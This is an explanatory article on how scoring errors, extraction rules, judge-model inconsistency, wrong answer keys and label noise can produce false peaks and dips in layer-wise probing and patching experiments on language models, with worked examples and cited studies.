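# Grading noise and false architectural signals in layer-wise experiments on language models

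## What do layer-wise experiments on language models measure?

A layer-wise experiment, or layer sweep, repeats one measurement or one change at every layer of a language model and compares the results. The model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and text passes through them in order. Plotting the scores against layer number gives a layer curve. Most people who draw these curves work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does from its internal computations, and they want to know where in the stack something happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this search as a standard first step before probing a model, steering it or editing its stored knowledge.

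Each point on a layer curve is a score that depends on both the model's output and the procedure used to grade it. If the procedure makes mistakes, or favours one way of writing an answer over another, the curve can have a peak that has little to do with the layer itself. This problem has no settled name. Here, "grading noise" means differences in score that come from the grading procedure rather than the correctness of the answers.

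### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each token's position is called the residual stream.

A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, so that the vector at "bank" can come to depend on whether "river" stood earlier in the sentence. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Write $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$ and leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, as Barez and colleagues do, and a layer comes down to two additions:

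$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer adds to the stream and can cancel earlier material only by adding its negative. The stream after layer 20 is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of forty components (twenty attention parts and twenty MLPs), and the layer-20 point on a layer curve reflects that whole sum. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that any component can affect any later one through the stream, even when the two are not adjacent.

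### A probe at one layer

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations at one layer. Activations, including the residual stream, are the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce an output.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know where a model registers that an addition needs a carry. The experimenter writes a few hundred additions, labels each one "carry" or "no carry", runs the model on them, and saves the residual-stream vector at, say, layer 12 and the last token of the prompt. Most of the saved vectors go into fitting a classifier,

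$$\hat{y} = g(W h_{12} + b),$$

in which $W$ and $b$ are the fitted numbers and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. A probe of this form is linear, and the model itself stays as it was. The share of the remaining additions on which $\hat{y}$ agrees with the label is the probe's accuracy at layer 12. Doing the same at every other layer gives the curve.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used 7,744 separate classifiers, or probes, for carries and result digits in two versions of a model, and reported every layer instead of picking the best one on the test questions. The probes detected carries well at the final prompt token, but no single linear probe reliably recovered the eventual result digit there. The carry results show that the information is present in a form a linear classifier can pick up, but not that the model uses it,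 since a vector can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

Because the stream accumulates, a probe at layer 20 may succeed on something that layer 5 wrote. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) largely avoids this by training its probes on the difference between the stream after a layer and the stream before it. The "logit lens" produces another kind of curve and needs no training. It uses the model's own final conversion to turn the stream at an intermediate layer into token scores, then checks whether the correct token scores highest. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) computes a per-layer accuracy this way, with the caveat that the final normalisation does not quite fit the intermediate vectors.

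Researchers often summarize a probe curve with a few numbers. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports the layer with the highest accuracy, the first layer at which accuracy reaches 0.6 (the "onset"), the onset as a fraction of the model's depth, and the share of layers at or above 0.6. These summaries are convenient, but a small difference in accuracy can produce a large difference in layer number. If the curve is nearly flat around 0.6, a change of one percentage point can shift the onset by several layers.

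### Patching and other interventions

An intervention is any change inside the model at a chosen layer. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measures how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The model gets "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right continuation is "Paris", and the experimenter saves its activations.
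2. **Corrupted run.** The model gets "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome".
3. **Patched run.** The model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place the experimenter overwrites its activation with the one from the clean run.

If the patched run moves back towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried information that bears on the answer. A common measure is the logit difference $LD$, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and the usual normalised recovery is

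$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

In a hypothetical example where $LD$ is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, $R = 3.5/7 = 0.5$, so the patch has restored half of the gap. An $R$ of 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats values outside that range as a sign that the patched location interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation, but they can also come from a small denominator. If the clean and corrupted runs differed by only 0.2, a stray shift of 0.1 would count as recovering half of the gap.

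Some of the shape of a patching curve follows from the set-up alone. Suppose two prompts of equal length differ only in the landmark's name, and we patch the residual stream at the tokens of that name. Before layer 1, the patch turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so $R = 1$. After the last layer, the patch has no effect because the prediction comes from the final position, so $R = 0$. The curve must fall between these points in any transformer, so only the location and steepness of the drop can provide new information.

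What a patch measures also depends on its direction. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the two tests can disagree. If an output requires both components A and B, restoring only one of them does not restore the output, but corrupting either one breaks it. They also warn that a clean activation at layer $N$ comes from a run in which every earlier layer was also clean, so patching it in can restore the effects of earlier layers that the experimenter did not patch.

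Ablation replaces an activation with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, to test which behaviors fail without it. Steering adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at one layer. The vector is often the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Layer duplication runs a block of layers more than once before continuing to the later layers. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) does this with the middle layers of trained models, without retraining them.

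### How an output becomes a number

The scorer is whatever turns an output into a score. In the most common measures, it ranges from a subtraction to a second language model.

| Measure | Where the number comes from | Does it involve grading? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | The model's probability for a token that the experimenter has named as correct | No |
| Logit difference | The logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong token | No |
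| First-token choice | The highest-scoring token among a few permitted labels, such as A to D | No reading of text, only a comparison with the correct label |
| String match or parser | A program looks for the expected string in the written answer, or extracts a number and compares it with the key | Yes, by fixed rules |
| Model as judge | A second model reads the written answer and gives a verdict | Yes, by a model that can itself be wrong |

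Human graders belong with the last two rows of the table. Probe accuracy falls outside the table because nobody grades an answer, but the probe's labels may contain errors.

The same paper can use more than one of these measurements. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects one of nine sentences into a model's activations. A probe then tries to identify the sentence from the residual stream, and the model's answer is whichever label from 1 to 9 scores highest at the last prompt token. Neither measurement requires anyone to interpret a written reply.

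After the model writes out its answer, someone or something has to interpret it. *A rigor-matched audit of periodic-step layer skipping for efficient llm inference* (2026) scores models by exact match on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. With no layers skipped, its smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, got 26% under one evaluation seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run) and 14% under each of two others. These results don't show how much of the spread, if any, came from the matching rule, but they show roughly how much such a score can vary while the model's layers stay the same. When there is no short correct string to look for, a judge scores the answer instead. *PatchBench* (2026), which tests methods that alter activations to repair a model's failures, scores the replies with the help of a classifier model called WildGuard.

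Measures without grading escape the misreading of text, though the choice among them can still change where a curve peaks.

### What people conclude from a layer curve

An architectural claim is a claim that a layer pattern reflects how the model is built or organised. Most claims drawn from layer curves are of three kinds, which go with different curve shapes.

A probe's accuracy shows what a classifier can read at a given layer, and a peak in accuracy suggests that the layer matters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that separated true from false statements with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and takes such results to show that the model determines truth in its early to middle steps. The accuracy alone does not show that the model determines truth at that layer.

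Patching is a causal test, but its peaks also depend on the set-up. Zhang and Nanda restored clean MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five neighbouring layers at a time, on prompts about facts. When they corrupted the prompts by adding random noise to the subject's token vectors, a clear peak appeared around layer 16. When they instead swapped the subject for a similar one, as in the Colosseum example, the peak hardly stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. They do not call the noise result an illusion, but the two methods give rather different impressions of layer 16.

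A step, or a region that behaves differently from the layers around it, suggests a boundary between two stages. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) argues, using probes among other evidence, that models answer multiple-choice questions in two stages, first selecting an option and then linking it to its letter. Duplication experiments have led to similar claims. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tested every candidate interval of layers on WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark, and found that repeating layers 10–13 worked best in Gemma 2-2B. In other models, the best interval was roughly 40–60% of the way through the layers. The paper connects this pattern with an earlier account of inference in stages.

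Some models alternate between layers whose attention covers the whole text and layers whose attention covers only a recent stretch of it. If every second point on such a model's curve is high, the pattern can look like an effect of layer type.

All of these readings usually begin with a sweep, which is a form of what Heimersheim and Nanda call exploratory patching. The experimenter changes one component at a time, often across all layers, to get an idea of which parts of the model take part in a task. They distinguish this from confirmatory patching, in which the experimenter starts with a definite hypothesis about which components matter for the task. The experimenter then patches many components at once, for instance all those that should be irrelevant if the hypothesis is right, and checks whether the model still performs as predicted. A peak in a sweep therefore supplies a hypothesis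 that a confirmatory experiment would still need to test.

### An invented example

Every number in this example is made up. A model has 32 layers. An experimenter gives it 200 arithmetic questions, and a short program extracts a number from each written answer and compares it with the answer key. With no intervention on the model, the program marks 140 answers correct, or 70%.

The experimenter then patches one layer at a time with activations saved from another run and asks the model all 200 questions again for each layer, which produces 6,400 more answers over the full sweep. The layer curve peaks at a layer where the program marks 146 answers correct, or 73%. The net rise of six comes from nine questions that go from wrong to right (gained items) and three that go from right to wrong (lost items). These twelve discordant items are the only ones whose marks differ between the two conditions.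 The program marks 137 of the rest right both times and 51 wrong both times.

The same rise of three percentage points, from 140 to 146, could come about in several ways. The patch may have helped the model with nine questions it had been unable to do and harmed three others. The model may have had some of the nine right all along, but written them in a form that the program could read only the second time. Or the layer may have come out on top of the 32 by chance, and the experimenter noticed it for that reason.

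## How can scoring errors produce a layer pattern?

A scorer can go wrong by rejecting a right answer or by accepting a wrong one. Let $p$ be the true accuracy at some layer, meaning the share of answers that really are right. Let $s$ be the share of right answers that the scorer marks correct, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it marks correct. The observed accuracy $q$ is then

$$q = s\,p + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p.$$

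A perfect scorer has $s = 1$ and $f = 0, so $q = p$. Epidemiologists use the same equation for diagnostic tests, where $s$ is the sensitivity and $1-f$ the specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to models as judges and show that the observed score is too high when $p$ is below $f/(1-s+f)$ and too low when $p$ is above it. For $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.02$, this threshold is about 0.29, and a true accuracy of 0.70 gives an observed score of 0.671.

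A layer curve is about differences, so a constant bias does little harm. Write 0 for the run without an intervention and $\ell$ for a layer. Subtracting one observed accuracy from the other and rearranging gives

$$q_\ell - q_0 = (s_\ell - f_\ell)(p_\ell - p_0) + (s_\ell - s_0)\,p_0 + (f_\ell - f_0)(1-p_0).$$

Only the term with $p_\ell - p_0$ depends on a change in how many answers are right. The rest comes from the scorer.

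### Constant error rates

If $s$ and $f$ are the same at every layer, the equation reduces to $q_\ell - q_0 = (s-f)(p_\ell - p_0)$. With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.02$, the factor $s-f$ is 0.93, so a true five-point effect appears as 4.65 points. A worse scorer, with $s = 0.70$ and $f = 0.30$, flattens the curve more, and the same effect appears as two points. On average, a true difference of zero stays at zero and the peak stays at the same layer.

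*Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018), a paper on epidemiological methods, warns that a common reason for dismissing measurement error can fail dramatically when the error in the outcome depends on the exposure, which in a layer sweep is the layer. People often reason that errors unrelated to the exposure usually, though not always, pull an effect towards zero, so a large observed effect must be even larger in truth.

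### Random errors

The rates $s$ and $f$ are averages, and a scorer that makes random mistakes will deviate from them in any one run. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 2% of gradings, independently each time, and grades the same 200 answers twice. An answer's two marks differ when exactly one of the verdicts is wrong, which happens with probability $2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0392$, so about eight of the 200 answers will get different marks on average. Gains and losses cancel on average, but the net difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{7.84} = 2.8$ answers, or 1.4 percentage points.

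At its best layer, the hypothetical sweep had twelve discordant items and a net rise of six. A judge of this kind would produce eight of those twelve by itself. A rise of six is about two standard deviations, which is not unusual for the highest of 32 layers.

Experimenters usually grade the baseline once and compare every layer with it. The judge's random errors on the baseline therefore shift the whole curve up or down, with a standard deviation of about one point. Roughly another point of scatter varies from layer to layer. A few wrong verdicts that lower the baseline score can make nearly every layer look helpful.

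A deterministic scorer, such as a string match or a parser, always gives the same text the same mark, even if the mark is wrong, so it adds none of this noise on items whose output text is unchanged. In the invented example a program does the marking, so the answer text must have changed on all twelve discordant items. The program can still mark the new text wrongly on those items after marking the old text correctly.

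A judge model's consistency depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier repeat-grading studies in which judges gave the same verdict over 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. If those rates held for right-or-wrong marks on 200 answers, there would be about 10 discordant items at temperature 0 and 60 at temperature 1, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 3.9 points respectively.

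Temperature 0 does not make a judge fully repeatable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 gave identical scores in all three runs for 94% of items. Repeatability also depends on the type of answer. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, the most repeatable judge in *Rating Roulette* (2025) was consistent across three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Grading several times reduces independent errors but does not correct a judge that makes the same mistake each time. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of three gradings would cut the number of discordant items from eight to about 0.5. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found judges whose scores were consistent but wrong, each biased in its own direction, so that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate". *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two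 small judges and found that the more repeatable one, LLaMA-3-8B, agreed less well with human ratings. Its mathematics scores had almost no correlation with the human ones (0.026).

### Error rates that depend on the layer

If $p$ is 0.70 at every layer and $f$ is fixed, but $s$ falls from 0.98 to 0.90 at one layer, the observed accuracy there drops by $0.08 \times 0.70 = 0.056$, or 5.6 points. With 200 questions, there are 140 right answers at every layer, but the scorer rejects about three of them at most layers and fourteen at this one. The curve therefore dips at this layer even though the model's true accuracy is unchanged.

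A rise in $s$ makes a false peak in the same way. The invented sweep's rise from 70% to 73% could come from a model with 150 right answers in both conditions, if the program could read 140 of them without the patch and 146 with it. In that case, $s$ would rise from 0.933 to 0.973. Asking more questions would not help, because random scatter shrinks as the question set grows, but a difference in $s$ stays the same size and becomes more statistically convincing.

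A rise in $f$ can hide a drop in true accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic scorers used to train language models, including one in which judges approved a response that consisted of a single colon. Suppose an intervention at some layer damages the output so badly that true accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.40, and the judge accepts half of the wrong answers, so $f$ rises from 0.02 to 0.50. If $s$ stays at 0.95, observed accuracy goes from 0.671 to 0.680, and the curve would barely change at that layer.

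Because $s$ is an average over different kinds of question, it can change even when the scorer and the style of the answers stay the same. For example, a parser might read every whole number but only three quarters of fractions. If an intervention makes the model answer ten more whole-number questions correctly and ten fewer fraction questions, its true accuracy doesn't change. But the score reflects all ten gains and, on average, only 7.5 of the losses, so on a set of 200 questions it rises by 1.25 points.

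*Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) points out that even a properly blinded randomised trial can wrongly find an effect if the treatment makes the outcome easier or harder to detect. Layer interventions could easily affect detection in this way, because they act on the model that writes the text the scorer reads.

### How an intervention changes what the scorer can read

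Many parsers depend on a fixed phrase or marker before the answer. For the arithmetic set GSM8K, the usual strict rule looks for a number after four hash signs, and the usual flexible rule takes the last number in the reply. *zip2zip++* (2026) compares an uncompressed Phi-3.5-mini with two versions that work on compressed token sequences. Under the strict rule, the uncompressed model scored 37% and the compressed versions scored 4% and 22%. Under the flexible rule, the scores were 75%, 36% and 68%. If the flexible scores are roughly true, the strict rule's $s$ was about 0.49 for the uncompressed model and 0.11 and 0.32 for the compressed versions. Compression did lower accuracy, but the strict scores make the relative loss look much larger than it was.

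A model can also follow the template too literally. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), Qwen3.5-2B copied the whole template, including the placeholder tags around the number, when it received certain images. In two such conditions, it scored 0.6% and 1.7% on GSM8K under the strict scorer, but 81.4% and 78.1% under a lenient one.

Extra words cause the opposite problem, because they can make a rule that takes the last number pick the wrong one. *vSkipper* (2026), a paper on skipping layers, contains the clearest example. A checkpoint of the model added a line stating its confidence after the answer, so when it answered 594 with 95% confidence, the flexible rule extracted 95. In about a fifth of the base model's replies, the marker was missing or followed by something the strict rule could not parse, such as a dollar sign. As a result, the checkpoint scored 5.53 points below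 the base model under the flexible rule and 5.31 points above it under the strict rule, though both are stock rules.

Shorter replies can raise or lower $s$. A reply of just "18" lacks the marker that a strict rule needs. But it also has no stray numbers that a last-number rule could mistake for the answer, and a longer reply may hit the length limit before reaching an answer. An intervention that shortens replies could therefore produce a gain under one rule and a loss under another without changing the model's arithmetic.

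Changing the prompt can cause the same scoring errors, which makes them easy to study. *FAER* (2026) scored replies to 512 GSM8K questions under an original prompt and under one with an added suffix. Its older parser marked 396 replies correct with the original prompt and 433 with the suffix, an apparent gain of 7.2 points. A better parser, run on the same saved replies, marked 439 and 435 correct, so the gain disappeared. Nearly all of it had come from replies that the older parser could not read.

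Such changes can happen at particular layers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models and examined the text as well as the scores. In Mistral-7B, removing certain layers caused a spike in malformed code blocks, which they note can disrupt automatic scoring. Removing layer 24 made the model ramble after a valid response. Task scores did not drop, but they might have under a rule that grades the last number in the output.

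The same experiments also show that scoring errors don't explain every drop in accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 simple sums and checked only whether the correct digit was the most likely next token, so the score did not depend on a written reply. Accuracy still fell sharply when they removed layers near the middle, and the falls corresponded to the drops on GSM8K. One pruned model wrote that 32 times 6 is 364. A better parser would not have made that answer correct, and $p$ itself had fallen.

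Without a check that separates failed reasoning from a collapse in the format of the replies, it is hard to tell which has happened. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) switched off a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention), and GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.4% to 2.6%. The paper draws no conclusion from this, partly because the experiment did not separate the two possibilities. I think that is the right decision, even though the drop is so large.

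Here $p$ describes the answer as written, which may be worse than the answer the language model could have given. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, asked a model when the Azores were discovered. It wrote "Around 1427" before pruning and "the 15th century" afterwards, but the pruned model still picked the right date from a list of four. A scorer that rejects the vaguer answer is following the answer key, so the change in score comes from the question format and not from $s$.

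### Measured error rates

Rule-based scorers mostly err by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three popular ones for mathematics and found precision above 99%, but recall as low as 0.78 on a hard dataset. Recall is $s$. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, which differs from $1-f$. With $p = 0.70$ and $s = 0.90$, for example, 99% precision means $f$ is about 2%. These errors are much more common outside mathematics, where Gupta and Joshi report recall of 0.35 to 0.58 for general-science questions.

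When a scorer rejects a correct answer, the reason is often trivial. *TinyV* (2025) lists differences of language, formatting and notation as the most common causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, isolated such differences by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning and testing four widely used scorer configurations on the rewrites. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For one library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop at the end was enough to turn an accepted answer into a rejected one. Real models do not produce these variants at equal rates, so the figures do not translate directly into $s$, but they show that an intervention could change a model's score just by changing the whitespace or punctuation in its answers.

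Xin also found a scorer whose $f$ depends on the size of the number. It accepts relative errors of up to one part in ten thousand, so it marks an answer that is off by one as wrong when the correct number is below 10,000 and as right otherwise. It would therefore miss small errors that an intervention causes in large sums.

The choice of extraction rule can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three rules to one set of GSM8K replies from Qwen3-8B and got scores of 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), switching from the flexible to the strict rule changed the marks on 91 of 200 saved replies (45.5%) from correct to incorrect. The experiment was about the effect of storing the model's weights at lower precision, which changed 28.7% of the marks.

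The flexible rule can also score replies incorrectly. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a gap between two conditions almost vanished under this rule, with 816 correct answers against 818. It also notes that the last number in a reply may be an intermediate result, so the near-tie does not prove that formatting caused the whole gap.

Model judges tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) counted the errors of both kinds of scorer on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers, including 0.028672, which equals the fraction in the key, and wrongly accepted none. The model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Dividing these counts by 500 understates the judge's error rates,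 which are shares of only the right answers or only the wrong ones. At least 81 of the answers were right, so at most 419 were wrong, and the judge's $f$ must have been at least 168/419, or 0.40.

That judge was a poor one, and the tendency has exceptions. Gupta and Joshi mention a scoring model that, in a test with artificially corrupted answers, accepted only 2% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the right ones. A judge is also not always worse than a fixed rule. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based scorer accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini-2.0-Flash had marked correct, while a model trained for grading accepted 78.7%. Some of Gemini's marks may be wrong, but disagreements were most common when the answer was a list or a string of words, where one would expect a fixed rule to fail.

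The answer key can be wrong as well. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites a practical ceiling of about 96% on the benchmark ArabicMMLU because of incorrect keys. The report also describes an audit of 15 benchmark sets that removed faulty items. For about half of the removed items, at least two of three judges attributed the fault to the keyed answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong keys in a 28-question statistics exam by checking the questions that at most one model had answered correctly. Such errors also spread because new benchmarks copy items from old ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones.

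A wrong key is the same at every layer, so for the most part it lowers and flattens the curve. It can bend the curve only where an intervention changes the answers to the affected questions. If 4% of the keys in a 200-question set are wrong, that is eight questions, and they can shift the comparison between two layers by four points at the very most. An intervention that corrected the model's answers to those eight would look harmful. (Wrong labels in the training data of a probe are a different problem, because the probe learns from them.)

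### Correcting the score

If $s$ and $f$ are known, solving the first equation for $p$ gives the true accuracy:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the version for language models. People grade a sample of the answers, and comparing the scorer's marks with theirs gives estimates of $s$ and $f$. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for instance, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so $s = 0.871$ and $f = 0.032$. The paper applied these rates to 65,704 pairs and listed as a limitation that the rates might not be constant across them.

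That limitation is the main difficulty in a layer sweep. In the earlier example of a false dip, $p = 0.70$ at every layer, $f = 0.02$, and $s$ falls from 0.98 to 0.90 at one layer, so observed accuracy falls from 0.692 to 0.636. An experimenter who measured $s$ and $f$ only on the baseline would correct 0.636 to $(0.636-0.02)/0.96 = 0.642$, which increases the false drop from 5.6 to 5.8 points. Using that layer's own $s$ gives $(0.636-0.02)/0.88 = 0.70$, which removes the dip.

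Lee and colleagues argue that $s$ and $f$ can be carried over from one dataset to another because the judge and its prompt stay the same. They also discuss a version in which the judge also responds to features such as length and style. In a sweep, the judge and prompt stay the same but the answers change, so $s$ and $f$ need to be estimated separately for each condition.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a shared correction made a judge's error larger. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult question-answering benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw marks of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same $s$ and $f$ put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. The judge was much worse at telling right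 answers from wrong ones for Gemma, with an $s-f$ of only 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by a small $s-f$ magnifies any mismatch.

Separate corrections brought the estimate to −0.2 points, but its interval, from −63.5 to +52.8, reflected the uncertainty and was too wide to be useful. Another method, which adjusts the judge's average using hand-graded answers from the same model, got the sign right but overestimated the difference at 14.9 points. Fiedler compared two models, but the same arithmetic applies to comparisons between layers.

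Correcting for grading errors also takes many hand-graded answers. An estimate of $s = 0.95$ from 100 answers known to be right has a standard error of 2.2 points, which at $p = 0.70$ adds about 1.6 points of uncertainty to the corrected accuracy. If two conditions are compared, each with its own estimate, the added uncertainty is about 2.3 points, nearly as much as the three-point rise in the invented example. Very small samples can give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one estimate of specificity rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. In an example from Lee and colleagues, where the judge has $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, getting an interval narrower than ten points takes about 200 hand-graded answers. Doing that for each of 32 layers takes 6,400 gradings, which is every answer in the invented sweep.

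It is usually easier to improve the scorer. *vSkipper* scored every condition with its strict rule when that rule found an answer and with its flexible rule otherwise. This combination read both the base model's unmarked answers and the answers followed by a confidence line. If $s$ is high at every layer, scoring errors can create only small differences between layers. For example, if $s$ never falls below 0.99, then at $p = 0.70$ its variation can account for at most 0.7 points.

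## How do wrong labels and surface cues shape a probe's layer curve?

Probing avoids the main danger of an intervention sweep. A probe only reads activations, so the model's answers and the labels a scorer gives them, including any wrong ones, are the same at every layer. Label errors unrelated to the activations therefore lower the whole curve without moving its peak.

Wrong labels become a problem when the errors correlate with something in the activations, such as answer length, because a probe can then learn to predict the errors. Even with correct labels, a probe's results can be misleading if a word in the prompt reveals the label.

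### Label errors unrelated to the activations

A common metric for probes is the AUC (area under the ROC curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, worked out what wrong labels do to this score. Let $\alpha$ be the share of labelled positives that are really negative and $\beta$ the share of labelled negatives that are really positive. Suppose also that the wrongly labelled items look like any other items of their true class. Now draw one labelled positive and one labelled negative. With probability $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$ both labels are right, and the probe ranks the pair correctly with probability $A$, the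 true AUC. With probability $\alpha\beta$ both are wrong, and the probability is $1-A$. In all other cases the two items belong to the same true class and the ranking is a coin toss. Adding these up gives

$$A_{\text{obs}} = (1-\alpha)(1-\beta)A + \alpha\beta(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\alpha(1-\beta)+\beta(1-\alpha)\right],$$

which simplifies to

$$A_{\text{obs}} - 0.5 = (1-\alpha-\beta)(A - 0.5).$$

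If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, the AUC's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 0.8. A layer with a true AUC of 0.90 then shows 0.82, and a layer with 0.70 shows 0.66. The curve is flatter, but the layers keep their order. A summary that uses a fixed threshold can still change. For example, an observed AUC of 0.60 now requires a true AUC of 0.625, so the first layer to reach 0.60 may be later than with clean labels.

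The formula also gives a way to test its own assumption. Even a perfect probe cannot score above $1 - (\alpha+\beta)/2$ against such labels, which is 0.90 in this example. If the error rates are known from hand-grading and a probe clearly scores above that ceiling, it must be predicting some of the errors.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, shrinks by the same factor. Plain accuracy does not always do so, and wrong labels can change which layer scores highest on it. In an invented example, half of the items are positive, 30% of those are wrongly labelled negative, and all the negatives are labelled correctly. At layer 10, a probe correctly classifies 90% of the true positives and 70% of the true negatives, so its true accuracy is 80%. At layer 20, the figures are 72% and 86%, so its true accuracy is 79%. Scored against the faulty labels,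 layer 20 has the higher plain accuracy, at 72.4% against 68%. Layer 10 still has the higher balanced accuracy on those labels, at 73.1% against 72.3%.

All of this assumes a fixed probe and a large test set. Wrong labels in the training set also harm the probe itself. Menon and colleagues show that a probe trained on such labels can still find the best ranking, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to $1/(1-\alpha-\beta)$, so noisier labels require more training data. With a few hundred examples, layers where the signal is faint may lose more than the formula predicts. In a small test set, wrong labels can also make one layer score higher than another by chance.

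### Probes that predict whether an answer is correct

Scoring errors enter a probe's curve most directly when the property to predict is whether the model's own answer was right, because the scorer then supplies the labels. In the notation of the scorer-error model, with true accuracy $p$ and observed accuracy $q$, the shares of wrong labels are

$$\alpha = \frac{f(1-p)}{q}, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-s)\,p}{1-q}.$$

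For $p = 0.70$, $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.02$, about 1% of the answers marked right are wrong and 11% of those marked wrong are right, so a true AUC of 0.90 would appear as 0.85. If the model is more accurate, with $p = 0.95$, the same AUC would appear as 0.70, because the model makes so few real mistakes that 49% of the answers the scorer marks wrong are right. Two models whose activations are equally informative can therefore have probe curves at very different heights because one answers more questions correctly.

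In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a probe of this kind. It reads the last layer's activations at the end of the question, before the model starts answering, and predicts what share of the model's 32 sampled answers will be correct. An answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer as a substring, ignoring case. The team checked 100 of these grades by hand on each of two question sets, using answers from Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of their eight models. On TriviaQA, the matching rule graded 98 answers correctly and wrongly rejected two. On WebQuestions, it graded 86 correctly, wrongly rejected eleven because of their formatting, and wrongly accepted three in which additional details made the answer incorrect.

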